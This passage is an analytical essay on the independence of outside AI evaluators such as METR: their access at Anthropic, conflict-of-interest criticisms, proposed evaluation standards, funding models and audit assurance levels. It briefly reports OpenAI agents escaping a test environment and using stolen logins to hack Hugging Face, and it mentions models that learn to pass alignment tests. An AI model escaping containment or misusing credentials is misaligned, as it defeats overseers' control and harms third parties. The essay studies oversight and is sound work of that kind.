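Many readers didn't distinguish that kind of influence from fraud. After *The Bell Curve* came out, the journalist Charles Lane counted 13 scholars in its bibliography who had received money from the Pioneer Fund, and some critics dismissed the book's sources for that reason alone. In 1990 the University of Delaware stopped Gottfredson from taking the fund's grants, but an arbitrator overturned the ban the next year. The ruling protected her academic freedom but couldn't make her findings more credible to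 people who distrusted the fund.

A study with a different sponsor can help check a finding whose funding is in doubt. The US National Institute on Aging helped pay for the Swedish study of separated twins, which found an even higher correlation in intelligence than the Minnesota study did. A reader who rejects all research paid for by the Pioneer Fund still has to account for the Swedish result.

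### METR's access at Anthropic

AI companies began giving evaluators much more internal access in 2026, partly because of an accident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen logins to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

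Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator whose staff have continuing, employee-like access inside a company. It would gain if companies took its advice, but its point about timing is correct.

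In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access and compared it to supervisors working inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block publication, but it can redact information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

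METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows what a visit like this can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Outsiders could not have produced even that wide a range without Anthropic's figures.

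METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, although an evaluator that only wanted to be invited back could have left the disagreement out of its review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

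Publication was the weak part. Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment under a right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it described in October. METR was free to describe the gaps and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, whereas Burt's readers did not.

### Objections to METR

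METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens that the companies normally charge for. It refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder had described METR as open to such donations within limits and admitted that it was not immune from conflicting incentives. Other evaluators set different limits on funding. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI also lists Google among the AI companies it has funding or contracts from.

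Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The free tokens METR receives may be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but concedes that this is unproven.

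The grant is the weakest of these points, because the money passes through two organisations and METR would presumably keep it after criticising Anthropic. The tokens matter more. METR can't pay salaries with them, but its evaluations could become much more expensive if a company stopped supplying them.

Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Two or three people can check one claim about research speed but can't supervise a company. Anthropic's power to end access, which a bank doesn't have over its supervisor, is the hardest objection to answer because it would apply to even the most scrupulous evaluator.

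Some White House officials distrust METR for another reason. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that they and some AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also point to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another person had just left Anthropic for METR.

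METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This addresses the specific charge but not the general worry that investigators and companies belong to the same social circle. AI companies and safety officials answered that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

They are right that expertise matters, since someone who has never trained a large model might not know which internal records to ask for. But medicine has the same problem and has found ways to limit it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites American heart specialists' rules for writing treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could similarly let a former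 Anthropic employee explain the company's systems to the team but have others draw the conclusions.

Joe Bak-Coleman, one of the two critics who exposed the false preregistration claim in 2023, has also used METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to criticize it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The paper compares METR and similar groups to environmental evaluators funded by charities that oil investors set up. Many reasonable people would trust such evaluators less, even if all the evaluators were honest.

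These critics would discount different findings. An official who thinks effective altruists exaggerate the danger can attribute a METR finding of high risk to the movement's influence, and Gyges can attribute a finding of low risk to METR's friends at Anthropic. METR will have the most trouble persuading people when its finding matches the bias they already suspect, and no hiring or donation policy would satisfy both kinds of critic.

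### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, twelve research organisations that call themselves the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five conditions for embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that could get more work if companies agreed. Here is how the conditions cover the six parts of independence:

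| Condition | Parts it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ownership or governance by AI companies, no other significant business with them and no reward that depends on findings; full editorial control; disclosure and mitigation of conflicts | Ownership, funding, staff ties, publication | Ordinary fees from the company; which staff ties are too close |
| 2. Several evaluators with different expertise, who may report their disagreements | Choice, publication | The company can still pick all of them |
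| 3. Openness about methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; redaction only for listed reasons and within a time limit | Publication | Who rules on whether a redaction fits the reasons |
| 4. Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Funding, access | Whether refusing to renew access counts as retaliation |
| 5. The same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and candid talks with staff | Access | How long the access lasts |

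The clearest rule covers ownership, which was never the main complaint about METR. The third condition would help with redactions, but perhaps not much. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to avoid helping competitors, and the letter accepts intellectual property as a reason to redact. Without a referee, the company that wants to hide something also decides whether it qualifies for redaction.

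The Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, deals with staff ties in more detail, but Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in it. Its employment question covers only work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. METR disclosed that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

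Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Such an evaluator would still be biased, because it would have a reason to be too harsh instead of too kind.

These gaps would be fairly easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years and about any talks about jobs, and it could bar evaluators from negotiating with a company until some months after they finish assessing it. In a small field, the second rule would make evaluators miss real opportunities, so their funders might have to pay them more.

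### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not cover a company's own employees, who usually know where the problems are. Two weeks after the letter came out, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety and oversight bodies on 8 October, the three denied mishandling anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

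OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

Chan reports that the researchers say OpenAI removed them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was removed for how he did it. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that former colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

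Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still send it something a policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who annoy it. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar cases to tell what happened, and OpenAI has published none of these.

The dismissals damage future evaluations regardless of who is right. An engineer who has read about them and isn't sure what the rules allow has good reason to answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. A company could prevent much of this by giving employees a written list of what they may not tell an evaluator and permitting them to discuss everything else. Any complaint about a conversation with an evaluator could go to a board committee before reaching the employee's manager.

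On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choices but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, OpenAI's main rival partly owns one of its assessors.

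### Other ways to arrange evaluation

Government institutes solve some of these problems because taxpayers fund them and no company can replace their directors. But they answer to politicians, who may want a particular result about a rival country's models, as CAISI's reports on DeepSeek illustrate. In the United States, companies also take part voluntarily, and Curi reports that the White House prefers the industry to police itself. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so a company can't simply end their access.

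*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit could have detected. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information and also assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't technically feasible yet.

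Relying on the company to select evidence can reduce an auditor's chance of finding a problem. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 incident logs reveal a serious problem. An auditor who reads 100 logs at random has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the company chooses the 100 logs, the chance could be zero, and the auditor's report might look the same. If the auditor stated an assurance level, readers would know about the difference.

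Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of them work for METR and Apollo, so these rules would bind their own employers.

Those rules don't settle who pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend a common fund. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. They would also rotate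 assessors after a set period so that none depends on one company for too long.

With the fund, the company under review would no longer pay or choose its evaluator, and no other proposal here achieves both so neatly. The fund would have less effect on access, because the company could still refuse to give evaluators access or leave the fund. Rotation also needs a supply of qualified assessors. METR has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so if one of them rotated METR out, METR would move to a competitor that already knew it well.

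Hiring several evaluators is another remedy, but the number matters less than how different they are. If *n* evaluators each make an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors correlate *ρ*, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}}$$

Ten evaluators who trained at the same companies and share the same assumptions might have errors with a correlation of 0.6. Averaging their results would reduce the typical error only to 80% of a single evaluator's, while averaging the results of two evaluators with unrelated errors would reduce it to 71%. Nobody has measured the real correlation for AI evaluators, but it's probably well above zero. Even the sponsors overlap, since METR lists Britain's AISI among its supporters.

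A more useful pair of evaluators might be METR and a team of bank examiners or security engineers with no history in AI safety, paid by a different sponsor. The second team would miss things that METR would notice, but if both teams could see the same records and write separate reports, readers could learn which conclusions depend on METR's outlook. The Swedish twin study provided this kind of check on the Minnesota results, and Bouchard didn't have to give up his grants for it to work.

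### Auditing without settled methods

All these arrangements depend on evaluators knowing how to check a company's claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that they do. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned in training to pass that kind of test.

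A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed rules about what counts as income, but has no such rules for checking an AI company's claim that its model poses a "low" risk. Governments have started to write some of the simpler ones. *Best Practice*, which the institutes of nine countries and the European Union produced through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring and to justify their choice of tasks. It covers automatically graded tests of a model but leaves out most of what is special about testing AI agents. It also leaves out how to interpret the results, which is where most of the disputes begin. Psychologists were no quicker to set standards for their tests, publishing them in 1954, almost 50 years after Binet's first test.

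Cotra's point is strongest for the risk of losing control. It applies less to narrower questions that evaluators can already check fairly well, such as whether a model can break into a given network or whether a company kept its promise to restrict a model. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would be useful for those questions now.

Cotra wants evaluators to behave more like scientists than auditors and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. They could check whether its evidence supported its conclusions, which would also help them tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks METR came close to this with its Hugging Face report, and that a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR published its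 assessment of Anthropic without most of the best evidence, so anyone who suspected that METR had misread that evidence couldn't check.
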